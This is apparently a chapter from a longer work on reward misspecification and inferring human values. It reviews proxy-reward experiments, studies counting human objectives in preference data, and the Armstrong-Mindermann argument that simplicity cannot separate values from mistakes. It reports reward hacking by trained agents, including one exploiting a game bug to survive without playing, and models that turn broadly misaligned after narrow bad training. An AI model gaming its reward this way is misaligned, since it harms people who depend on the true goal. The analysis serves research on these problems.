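Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated tasks (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward. To vary the agents' power, they changed the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied training time, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

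In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The kind of fault in the proxy seems to matter. Only one of the four proxies that gave the right concerns the wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four that replaced or ignored a concern. The ninth proxy, which measured the right thing in too small an area, also did harm. The researchers chose the cases themselves, and nine is too few to estimate a general rate.

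The epidemic task is the closest example of an objective with a weight of zero. The agent tightened or relaxed social distancing rules, and the proxy counted public health and the economy but not political cost. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. But it meant imposing strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection, and the true reward fell.

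The missing objective, political cost, was a large one. In the version of this task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections, while the proxy keeps a term with a weight of only 0.01 for smooth changes in policy. If the features are on similar scales, an L1 penalty would remove the smoothness term long before political cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence about objectives that the demonstrations never test, or that nobody lists, than about small ones that fall below a threshold.

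In a traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journey times. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway kept their speed, but the stopped car's passengers made no progress.

How to judge the insulin result depends on whose objectives count. Larger networks reduced medical risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues treated expected cost as the true reward, which a patient short of money might choose, though a richer patient could reasonably prefer the proxy.

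They also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. On the epidemic task, their three detectors scored 45%, 60% and 88%, where 50% is chance. The detector that scored 88% scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

These were small networks; the trusted policy for the epidemic had two hidden layers of 16 units. Later researchers have used the tasks mainly as test cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses three of them and adds two others. It builds a plausible starting policy for each task and finds that the proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy in all five, so an engineer who checked the proxies against ordinary behaviour would have approved them all.

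### When an omission does little harm

Theorem 1 depends on a shared resource, but sometimes the missing objective uses nothing that the machine can use, so the machine gains nothing by sacrificing that objective. Whether a resource is shared depends on what the machine can do, however. If a delivery van runs only by day, quiet at night competes with speed only once the van's software can set the timetable.

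Omitting an objective also does little harm if it has a small weight and limited room to fall. Suppose diversity and well-being have weights of 0.1 instead of 1 in the recommender example, where the squared attribute values add up to at most 100. Optimising only revenue and engagement then yields 14.14, against a best possible 14.21. A sparsity prior handles this case well, but small losses can add up. With 200 omitted attributes of weight 0.1, the best possible value would be 20, and the shortfall would be as large as when the two missing objectives had weights of 1.

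An omission can also be harmless because the proxy brings the missing objective with it. In one of the Riverraid tasks, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but flew further, and the game awards points for passing checkpoints, so the score rose too. (Some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without playing.)

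This protection lasts only as long as the correlation does. Proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated in most of the tasks Pan and colleagues examined, yet some agents still did harm. The correlation was lower for the agent that had learned to score highest on the proxy than it had been early in that agent's training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but stops doing so when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those the proxy was built on.

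Weak optimisation is safer only under some conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot which wastes no resources will raise utility near its starting point if its proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities there. At (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement have twice the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so optimising them raises utility until all four are equal. If the proxy had covered diversity and well-being instead, utility would have risen only to 18.8 while the slack lasted, and then fallen.

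The covariance from the limited-optimisation result gives a similar test for linear rewards. If the true reward has two objectives that vary equally across the starting policies, and the proxy keeps only the one with the larger weight, the covariance is positive even when the objectives are completely opposed. A little optimisation therefore helps. An L1 penalty tends to delete the smaller weights, which helps here. But twenty deleted objectives with weights of 0.1 could reverse the sign if they all conflict with a kept objective whose weight is 1. In the railway example, the covariance is −0.01 if all four settings start out equally likely, so even slight optimisation hurts, although the agent is right about three of the settings.

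How far a proxy reward can safely be optimised depends partly on how often the true goal and the proxy's error take extreme values. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common for the goal, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. When an objective is missing, the error is whatever that objective would have contributed, so the dangerous objectives to omit are those, such as safety, where rare outcomes are very bad. An omission can also do harm without giving a bad output the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output that earns a moderate proxy reward, if the system initially produces that output more often than the best one.

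An engineer can check some of this in advance, for example by measuring how far a system's behaviour has moved from the demonstrations. The correlation is harder to check because that requires measuring the missing objective under the new behaviour, and an engineer who knew to measure it could have added it to the reward.

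## How many objectives people have, and how many their choices show

The damage a sparsity prior can do depends on how many objectives a person has. A reward with five weights may leave nothing out if a driver cares about five things, but if she cares about five hundred, a reward fitted to a few thousand choices will probably omit most of them. The evidence on this question is easy to misread because people who call human values simple or complex are often talking about different quantities.

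### Four quantities

- The number of objectives is how many things a person cares about for their own sake.
- The dimensions of difference are the independent ways in which weights vary from one person to another.
- The predictive features are the ones a model needs to predict a given set of choices to a given accuracy.
- The description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete account of a person's values.

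In a hypothetical village, everyone cares about the same 50 things and gives them the same weights, except that people disagree about how much quiet matters. Each villager has 50 objectives, but the villagers differ along only one dimension. If they choose between flats that differ only in rent and size, those two features predict every choice. If one of the 50 objectives is fairness, describing it fully might take a shelf of books. In a second village, each person cares about exactly one of a hundred hobbies, so everyone has a single objective, but the villagers differ along 99 dimensions.

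An algorithm that learns from choices can only find predictive features, while the harm from an omission depends on objectives.

### Intricate values or a narrow channel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that human values have a long description and that no short principle generates them. In his account, evolution gave people many separate drives, such as curiosity, play and a taste for beauty, rather than a single drive to reproduce. Each evolved because it helped their ancestors to reproduce. He also argues that value is fragile. In a 2009 essay, he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so fills the future with one highly optimised experience, repeated for ever.

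This thought experiment supports the worry about missing objectives, but it doesn't show how many objectives people have. It requires only that one important objective be left out, so it applies equally to someone with twelve objectives and someone with twelve hundred.

The opposing view comes from the LessWrong post that used Abbeel and Ng's formula to argue that high-dimensional values would be unlearnable. The post draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a steering system of innate drives and a learning system that those drives train. If everything that motivates a person has to pass between the two systems through a few channels, a long list of rewards r shrinks to a short list of signals s. According to the post, human values are inconsistent because this summary loses information and treats some different situations as the same.

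A channel that carries only a few signals may still need a long description, because each signal could have an elaborate definition. According to the post, Byrnes himself puts the steering system at thousands of lines of pseudocode.

A more serious objection, from one commenter, is that simple reward signals can train a mind to have complicated values, because the mind also learns from its experiences. Language models show this is possible in principle, since their basic training adjusts billions of weights to reduce one number, the prediction error. Narrow channels can also carry a lot of information over a lifetime. Ten channels at one bit a second each would deliver about six billion bits in thirty years of waking life.

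The commenter doubts that the channel explains much in any case, because any effective learning algorithm already needs a strong bias towards simple solutions. He thinks human values are small enough to leave the brain some spare capacity, but he doesn't think they are especially simple.

At least some learned concerns seem to be more than means to the innate signals, although a defender of the post could argue otherwise. A woman who cares about a friend would probably refuse a drug that gave her the same feelings without the friend. A machine meant to respect her values therefore has to infer her concern for the friend, however few innate signals produced it.

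### One direction for goodness

Another exchange beneath the post concerns language models. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, for example by giving false medical advice. They can often control this change with one or a few directions in the model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers passed between its layers. One commenter took this as evidence that a very small subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality, and presumably that morality itself has a simple structure.

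The reply raised the elephant objection, that a direction is informative only if the model already has the concept. The first commenter then admitted to being "a bit glib" and distinguished the direction from the knowledge behind it. The direction places things on a scale from bad to good, while the model's conception of goodness is in the weights that the direction interacts with. Some models that can do this have only eight billion weights. At one byte per weight, a decent approximation of goodness fits into eight gigabytes, along with everything else the model has learned.

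In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a direction is a list of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about eight kilobytes, a millionth of the eight gigabytes.

A single direction also does not imply few objectives. A linear reward with a thousand non-zero weights is a single direction in feature space, given by its weight vector. Most reward models for chatbots end in a layer that computes a weighted sum of features, so they have one "goodness" direction whatever the people who supplied the data cared about.

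A single direction is therefore not evidence of a short description. The model's size, eight gigabytes, does set an upper limit on the description's length, but the limit is loose and depends on how accurately the model represents human values. It is far more than the 290 kilobytes and far less than the 290 gigabytes that Marklund and colleagues' bound required in two examples.

The first commenter still expects that fewer than ten principal components (independent directions of variation, in order of size) would explain about 95% of the variance in how people judge actions. Even if that is right, the remaining 5% could hold important objectives. Suppose an ordinary component has a variance of 1, and some objective matters in only one judgement in 10,000 but shifts that judgement by 10. The objective adds about 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the variance, so it would look like noise, even though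 it shifts that judgement ten times as far as the ordinary component typically does.

### What people say they value

Asking people directly gives larger numbers. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz had people in 20 countries rate 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and social order, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In 1992 he grouped the values into ten broad types and arranged the types in a circle, with compatible ones adjacent and conflicting ones opposite. The circle has two axes, one running from openness to change to conservation and the other from concern for oneself to concern for others. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 types.

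None of these numbers is a count of objectives. The two axes describe how people's values differ, while the ten and 19 values are different ways of dividing a continuous circle. Some of the 56 items, such as wealth, may be means to other ends, and a questionnaire can't discover a value it doesn't list. The ratings also involve no trade-offs, since people can rate social order highly without giving up any freedom. Still, the survey suggests that people recognise dozens of things as worth caring about, even though two axes summarise much of their disagreement.

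People may also value two things without having decided how much of one they would give up for the other. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may be incommensurable. Someone who values both solitude and friendship might not have weighed them against each other until a particular decision requires it. In that case, a list of weights misdescribes her, however many objectives it includes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks and settings where people are willing to trade off their values.

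### Principal components of preference data

The LessWrong post cites research on chatbots as evidence that a few dimensions capture most human preferences. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 550,000 pairwise comparisons of replies. People made only some of these comparisons, and a GPT model made others.

For each comparison, Luo and colleagues took a language model's internal vector for the preferred reply and subtracted the vector for the rejected one. They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. This gives one direction for each number in the vector, or 2,048 for their smaller model and 4,096 for the larger one, and each direction serves as a separate reward. To fit a new user, the method gives more weight to the directions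 that better predict a handful of that user's choices.

They tested this on five kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour, with five labelled examples of each. With the smaller model, the first 100 directions reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary reward model with a single output. Using more than 100 directions did not improve accuracy further.

However, 100 random directions reached 84.8%, which is 72% of the same gain. With the larger model, the ordinary reward scored 84.4% and the principal components 93.1%. Random directions scored 82.3% or 87.5%, depending on how the researchers drew them. The principal components are clearly better than random directions, but a good part of the smaller model's improvement comes from having many directions to adjust and a few examples to adjust them with.

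The method also uses surprisingly little information about what people prefer. Write z for the difference between the two vectors. The analysis starts from the matrix

Σ = average of z zᵀ

If an annotator had preferred the other reply, z would become −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ equals z zᵀ, so the matrix before centring would stay the same. Luo and colleagues first centre the data, which subtracts μμᵀ, where μ is the average of z. The judgements affect only that term, so annotators choosing at random would have produced the same matrix apart from it. The hundred directions therefore describe mainly how chatbot replies differ, and the preferences come in later, through the new user's examples.

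The directions don't match named concerns one to one either. In the smaller model, the same direction did best on humour and tied for best on user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not inspect the thousands of directions by hand, and they leave open whether the last hundred are noise or "meaningful subtleties". *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) similarly notes that this line of research has concentrated on prediction and personalisation and left open whether a human reader would find the learned components coherent.

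### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and can approximately rebuild the original vector from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list will correspond to one recognisable concept.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose output is a weighted sum of these entries. In the version based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 49,152 entries, and at most 144 are non-zero for any one reply. They varied that limit and scored each version on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models:

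| Non-zero entries allowed | Overall score | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 62.0 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| 96 | 62.2 | 55.2 | 86.3 |
| 144 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 82.4 |
| 196 | 62.4 | 54.7 | 80.0 |
| 240 | 62.9 | 60.3 | 70.8 |

Increasing the number of active features from 48 to 240 changed the overall score by less than one point, and lengthening the whole list from 24,576 to 98,304 entries made just as little difference. The engineer therefore chooses the number of features with almost no reason, based on the overall score, to prefer one number to another. Scores on individual parts of the test changed much more: with 240 active features, the model was better at factuality but 12 points worse at focus than with 48.

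There is no sign that sparsity made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' largest version scored 73.6, while a conventional model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8. But they do not report results for the same network without the autoencoder, so the effect of sparsity alone on accuracy is unknown.

Features can also outnumber objectives. GPT-4o, which described the features from examples, labelled one "Harmful actions and advice", another "Violence and crime" and a third "Instruction for committing illegal action". A person might count all three as the single objective of not helping anyone do harm.

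Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, kept far fewer features. They selected the 128 autoencoder entries whose activity most favoured preferred replies and the 128 that most favoured rejected ones. Each entry has a direction in the language model's internal space, so this gave 256 directions. They measured how far each reply's internal vector pointed along each direction and trained a small network on the results. The table gives its accuracy on two safety datasets and one about truthfulness:

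| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full internal vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selection loses at most 0.3 percentage points. Each dataset covers roughly one concern, either safety or truth, so this result doesn't show that people have about 256 objectives. Random directions do nearly as well, which suggests that the relevant information is spread widely through the vector and that many different sets of directions could recover it.

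Liu and colleagues do find that the sparse reward model gives slightly better results on all three datasets when they use the reward models to filter a language model's own replies for further training. They attribute this to features that remain more reliable when the replies differ from the training data. Reward models in general may lack such features, since *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that they rely too much on unstable ones. A feature with a large weight may therefore not be something that anybody prefers.

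### What a set of comparisons can measure

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, come closer to listing what annotators respond to. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired replies and had a language model describe each feature in words. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical comparison. A simple regression on those features then predicted which reply people chose.

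They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. By their calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that even fewer concepts, five to ten, account for much of the signal that text embeddings can predict in six datasets.

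These numbers are small, but they count only predictive features. The third of the signal that these features miss could come from a few strong preferences or hundreds of weak ones. Movva and colleagues tried longer lists of features, which added little accuracy and tended to repeat the same ideas. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so a preference for correct mathematics or working code had little chance to appear.

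The term "measurable preferences" refers to the features that vary between the two replies in a pair. If both replies in every pair take a secular view, the choices can't show whether anyone prefers a religious one. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models, and its features are largely about tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's replies came from one model, which was asked for four replies with diverse values, and its features include environmental issues and social justice. The difference in features probably comes more from how the researchers generated the replies than from what the two groups of annotators value.

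A preference inferred from choices can also have the wrong sign. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. But 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that the effect arose because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it matters to the user.

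Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The features clearly reflect something that people notice, but they miss many of the reasons people give. (People are also not very good at explaining their choices.)

Movva and colleagues also estimated how annotators' preferences differed. Annotators varied most in whether they liked paragraphs or bulleted lists, with about twice the spread of any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Annotators could disagree about layout because it varied in the replies, so the result doesn't show that layout is people's deepest disagreement.

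### Short lists of principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress preferences into written principles, such as "select the more polite output". They look for the list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. The algorithm uses a language model to explain individual choices, groups similar explanations and keeps one from each group. It then checks how often each principle predicts the right choice and keeps the best.

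By default it also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so it can miss a rare objective no matter how strongly people hold it. For example, if one comparison in 200 involves a dangerous request, it would drop a principle against helping with such requests even if that principle predicted every one of those choices correctly.

In the most informative test, Findeis and colleagues flipped the labels in a set of human judgements, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the preferred one. When asked only to pick the better reply, GPT-4o matched 27% of the flipped labels. When given a list of principles that the algorithm had extracted from 65 comparisons, it matched 66%. On the original labels, the list barely changed how often GPT-4o matched people's choices.

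For those original preferences, then, giving the language model no principles works nearly as well as giving it several. This is because the model already contains most of what it needs to predict the preferences, not because the preferences are simple. Findeis and colleagues mention research in which a model generalised from the single principle "do what's best for humanity". That principle helps only a reader who already has a good idea of what is best for humanity. The length of a list of principles therefore reflects how much a particular reader still needs to be told, which can be far less than the full description length of the preferences.

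Findeis and colleagues call the compression lossy and point out that different lists can explain the same data equally well. They also cannot show that annotators used the listed principles. Some lists included a preference for verbose or redundant replies, which probably few annotators would endorse as an objective.

### What people ignore when they choose

People often make decisions based on very little information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many everyday decisions are too hard to make optimally, so people use rules of thumb or settle for an option that is good enough.

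Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described one such rule, take-the-best, in 1996. A person using it compares two options on the most important cue and moves to the next cue only if the options tie. Gigerenzer and Goldstein devised it for questions such as which of two cities is larger, but someone could choose a flat in the same way.

Suppose a person choosing between pairs of flats has ten objectives in a strict order of importance, and any two flats have an even chance of differing on each. The top objective decides half of all choices, the next a quarter, and the tenth about one in a thousand. A model that includes only the top three, and picks at random when they tie, predicts about 94% of the choices correctly. The LessWrong post proposes to measure the dimensionality of values by finding where extra comparisons stop improving prediction. For this person, the improvement would slow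 long before the model had recovered all ten objectives.

Economists see similar behaviour in choice experiments, where people choose repeatedly between options such as train journeys that differ in fare, time and crowding. Many respondents appear to ignore some attributes, which economists call attribute non-attendance. To detect this, researchers either fit a model with several groups of respondents, some of which have certain weights fixed at zero, or ask people afterwards what they ignored. But Stephane Hess and David Hensher found evidence in 2010 that some people who said they had ignored an attribute had only given it less weight.

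Few economists would conclude that a person doesn't care about something whenever its estimated weight is zero. To estimate what someone would pay for a less crowded train, they usually divide the weight on crowding by the weight on money. If the person ignored the fares, the weight on money is zero and the formula divides by zero, as if she would pay any price. It is more believable that the fares in the experiment were too similar to be worth her attention.

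The standard model of such choices makes it easier to see how a zero can arise. For two options A and B, it gives

P(A) = σ( w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + … + wₖ[fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

A person may care about an attribute but rarely notice it. Suppose a shopper gives factory working conditions a weight of 1 but reads that part of the label only one time in ten. Because σ is nearly linear for small differences, on average she chooses as if the weight were 0.1. That is below the 0.2 threshold that deleted the driver's concern for cyclists, even though the shopper's true weight is well above it.

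Choices may also fail to show an objective because the options don't differ on it, as with the driver whose routes were all free of cyclists. If the law requires every flat to have a fire escape, a tenant's weight on fire escapes drops out of the formula.

An objective may also be so secure that small changes hardly matter. Suppose the value of safe drinking water is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the level of safety, and everyone in a town already has a level of 5. The slope there is about 0.007, so a linear reward fitted to the townspeople's choices gives water almost no weight. It predicts a loss of about 0.03 for a fall from 5 to 0, when the real loss is 0.99, roughly thirty times as much. A sparsity prior would probably remove the weight altogether. The townspeople would show how much they care about water only if something threatened the supply, and a machine that optimised the sparse reward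 would have no reason to avoid threatening it.

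## Why simplicity cannot tell objectives from mistakes

Anna visits her uncle almost every Sunday. He complains about her job, and she comes home upset. One explanation combines a short reward function, covering only her comfort and free time, with a bias that makes guilt hard for her to resist. Another adds a third term to the reward function, loyalty to her family, and needs no bias to explain the visits. A machine using the guilt explanation might try to help Anna by screening her uncle's calls, while one using the loyalty explanation might offer to drive her there.

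Either explanation could be true. If Anna values the relationship, explaining her behavior by guilt misclassifies an objective as a mistake. Explaining it by loyalty makes the opposite error if she dreads Sundays and wishes she could say no.

A small model shows how a sparsity penalty makes this choice. Let w be the weight on loyalty and b the strength of the guilt, and let a visit cost Anna one unit of comfort. With the σ from the standard choice model,

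P(visit) = σ(w + b − 1)

If Anna goes on 90% of Sundays, w + b is about 3.2, and observing more Sundays won't show how that total divides between w and b. An L1 penalty on w alone sets w to 0 and b to 3.2, however small λ is, because the planner can explain the visits without incurring the penalty. This deletes an objective that may be three times as important to her as her comfort. If the engineer leaves b out, as most IRL methods do, the model attributes nearly all of the 3.2 to loyalty, even when the real cause is guilt.

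The engineer could assume that guilt influences Anna's visits only when the uncle has phoned, and then use the Sundays without a call to measure loyalty by itself. But her visits can't confirm that assumption, since she might feel guilty every Sunday, whether or not he phones.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

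For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Anna's visits are therefore compatible with a love of complaints, or with a wish to ruin her uncle's Sundays. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the observer already knows all of π.

Ignorance of the reward can be very costly. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy a machine chooses, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. A short calculation shows why. Let V be the value of a policy under R, so that its value under −R is −V. The machine's regrets under the two rewards add up to

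(max V − V) + (V − min V) = max V − min V

At least one of them must be half that gap or more. The theorem follows from choosing the R with the widest gap, and Anna's behaviour rules out neither that R nor its opposite.

### Pairs that are too simple

The usual way around a result of this kind is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object, and apply it to the planner and reward together. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very short:

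| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces π | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and visits by reflex |
| Fully rational | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst policy | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She wants to do anything else and always fails |

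The planners in the paper consider only the immediate reward, while Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* uses fully rational and anti-rational planners. The result is the same because following π collects the highest (or lowest) possible reward at every step.

These pairs are short because short programs can build them from any compatible pair, such as the true one. One program applies the compatible pair's planner to its reward to get π, and another builds any row of the table from π. Each absurd pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the true pair, where c is the length of the extra code.

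Reversing the reward adds just as little complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person with the opposite reward and the opposite planner behaves identically. The two pairs differ only by two minus signs, so simplicity provides almost no basis for choosing between a person's values and their exact opposite.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express the operations above in short programs, as ordinary languages can. They would not apply to a language invented so that the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a billion characters.

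The bound also shows only that the absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than the true one. If a prior halves the probability for every extra bit, a true pair that is 500 bits shorter than its rivals is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as each of them. To conclude that simplicity selects an absurd pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be well above the minimum length. They argue for this informally and label it a conjecture.

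### Is the true pair longer than it needs to be?

Their argument starts from the fact that human errors are detailed. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to specify the size of this and many other biases in every situation. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, because Anna makes no mistakes in the first two rows of the table and everything she does is a mistake in the third.

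Armstrong and Mindermann add that behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as a bias. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles where many people break the standard rules of rationality, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore has to include somebody's judgement about rationality as well as the person's behaviour. Despite a few thousand years of interest in the subject, nobody has found a simple rule for extracting these judgements from behaviour.

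One critic replies that a pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Anna's brain combines goals with a flawed planning process, the shortest program for her behaviour might have to contain both. The absurd pairs would then contain the true pair plus the extra code, so they would be slightly longer. The critic also thinks the argument proves too much. A physicist could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list its entire history, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

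Armstrong answers that the true pair determines which actions are mistakes as well as the behaviour itself. Its description must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Unless the mistakes can be derived simply from the behaviour, that program is longer than the shortest one for the behaviour alone. Armstrong takes the failure to find a simple derivation as evidence that none exists.

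This is suggestive but not a proof, and the critic is right that the conjecture remains open. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because code that picks the worst option is as short as code that picks the best. So even if the true pair is among the shortest, the reversed pair probably is too.

### Charging more for the reward than for the planner

An L1 penalty doesn't measure program length. An editor's note above Armstrong's post says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other penalties, though it calls the argument suggestive. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* goes further and lists the failure of regularisation in IRL as a consequence of the result.

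Counting non-zero rewards does change the ranking. The zero reward in the first row of the table now gets the best possible score. The reward for following π has a non-zero entry in every state, so a sparsity prior penalizes it heavily. A reward and its negative still tie, because the penalty uses absolute values. If we put a sparsity prior on the reward alone and left the planner free, we would therefore infer that Anna wants nothing.

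A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes a more careful score for pairs of planners and rewards. It would favour pairs that predict what people do and rewards that are higher for the actions people take than for those they avoid. It would penalise complexity heavily in the reward and lightly in the planner. In his example, he picked up a kitchen knife one morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is enough to reject the anti-rational explanation. The zero reward gets no credit for distinguishing the two actions, and the heavy penalty counts against a reward that lists everything he does.

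The proposal handles all three absurd pairs sensibly, but Anna's case is harder. If loyalty adds 20 bits to the reward and guilt adds 30 bits to the planner, loyalty is the simpler explanation when all bits count equally. Guilt becomes simpler once a reward bit counts more than 1.5 times as much as a planner bit. The heavy penalty that removes absurd rewards can therefore remove loyalty too. Giving credit to rewards that match people's actions would favor loyalty, but it would also favor the conclusion that a gambler wants to lose.

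Another commenter suggests requiring a simple reward and a planner that is effective at achieving it, but notes that this tends to find simple instrumental goals instead of final ones.

Armstrong replies that any particular wrong reward is easy to reject, but many other wrong rewards are simpler than the true one. He says that an engineer who has added enough constraints to exclude them all has specified the right reward by hand. The first commenter objects, fairly, that each test excludes large groups of rewards at once. But the tests would also have to separate loyalty from guilt, and the sandwich doesn't do that.

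Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing assumptions about the reward or the planner, which can't be learned from observation. The price ratio of one and a half is an example. According to *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, programmers who "correct" an error in a value-learning system are often adding their own preferences to it. An engineer who adjusted that ratio until Anna's reward looked right would be doing this.

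Armstrong later argued that such an assumption can be much simpler than the reward it helps to find. He imagines a program that reads an agent's source code and looks for one component that scores histories and another that chooses actions using those scores. If it finds them, it returns the scoring component as the reward. The program might fit on a page even if the reward it returns is millions of lines long. It would find nothing in a human brain, so he hopes for a longer version that uses facts about how people think. People often agree about what others want, which gives some reason for optimism. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people already share such assumptions, but nobody has yet written them down in enough detail to use.

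### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, engineers rarely infer the planner and the reward together. They choose a standard model of the planner, usually one in which the person acts optimally apart from random noise, and infer only the reward. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate what happens when that model is wrong with the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the algorithm assumes that she knew the opening hours, it will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

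In another simulation, a person has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, the standard model assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much the task matters to her returns to roughly where it began. With a prior centred on zero, that estimate would be close to zero even though she completed the task. A model that allows for procrastination, by giving immediate effort more weight than future effort, never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

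Accurate predictions don't prevent this. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the true goal could be right every day, but small errors in its account of her plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the true goal to predict further details, such as which subjects a student revises, but they point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure have predicted text better than models built around it.

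In two papers from 2023 and 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed such errors mathematically and found that some are harmless. In the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir also use, a wrong value for the person's reliability (β here, α in their paper) only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong discount factor or model of the environment is more serious, and none of the standard behavioural models is robust to either. Skalse and Abate conclude that even mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

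For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 per day is just willing to give up 1 unit of comfort today for a benefit ten days later. The benefit must be worth about 2.9 units to her when it arrives, but an algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers a value of only 1.1. She would give up 2 units of comfort to get the benefit immediately, but a machine acting for her on the algorithm's estimate would refuse.

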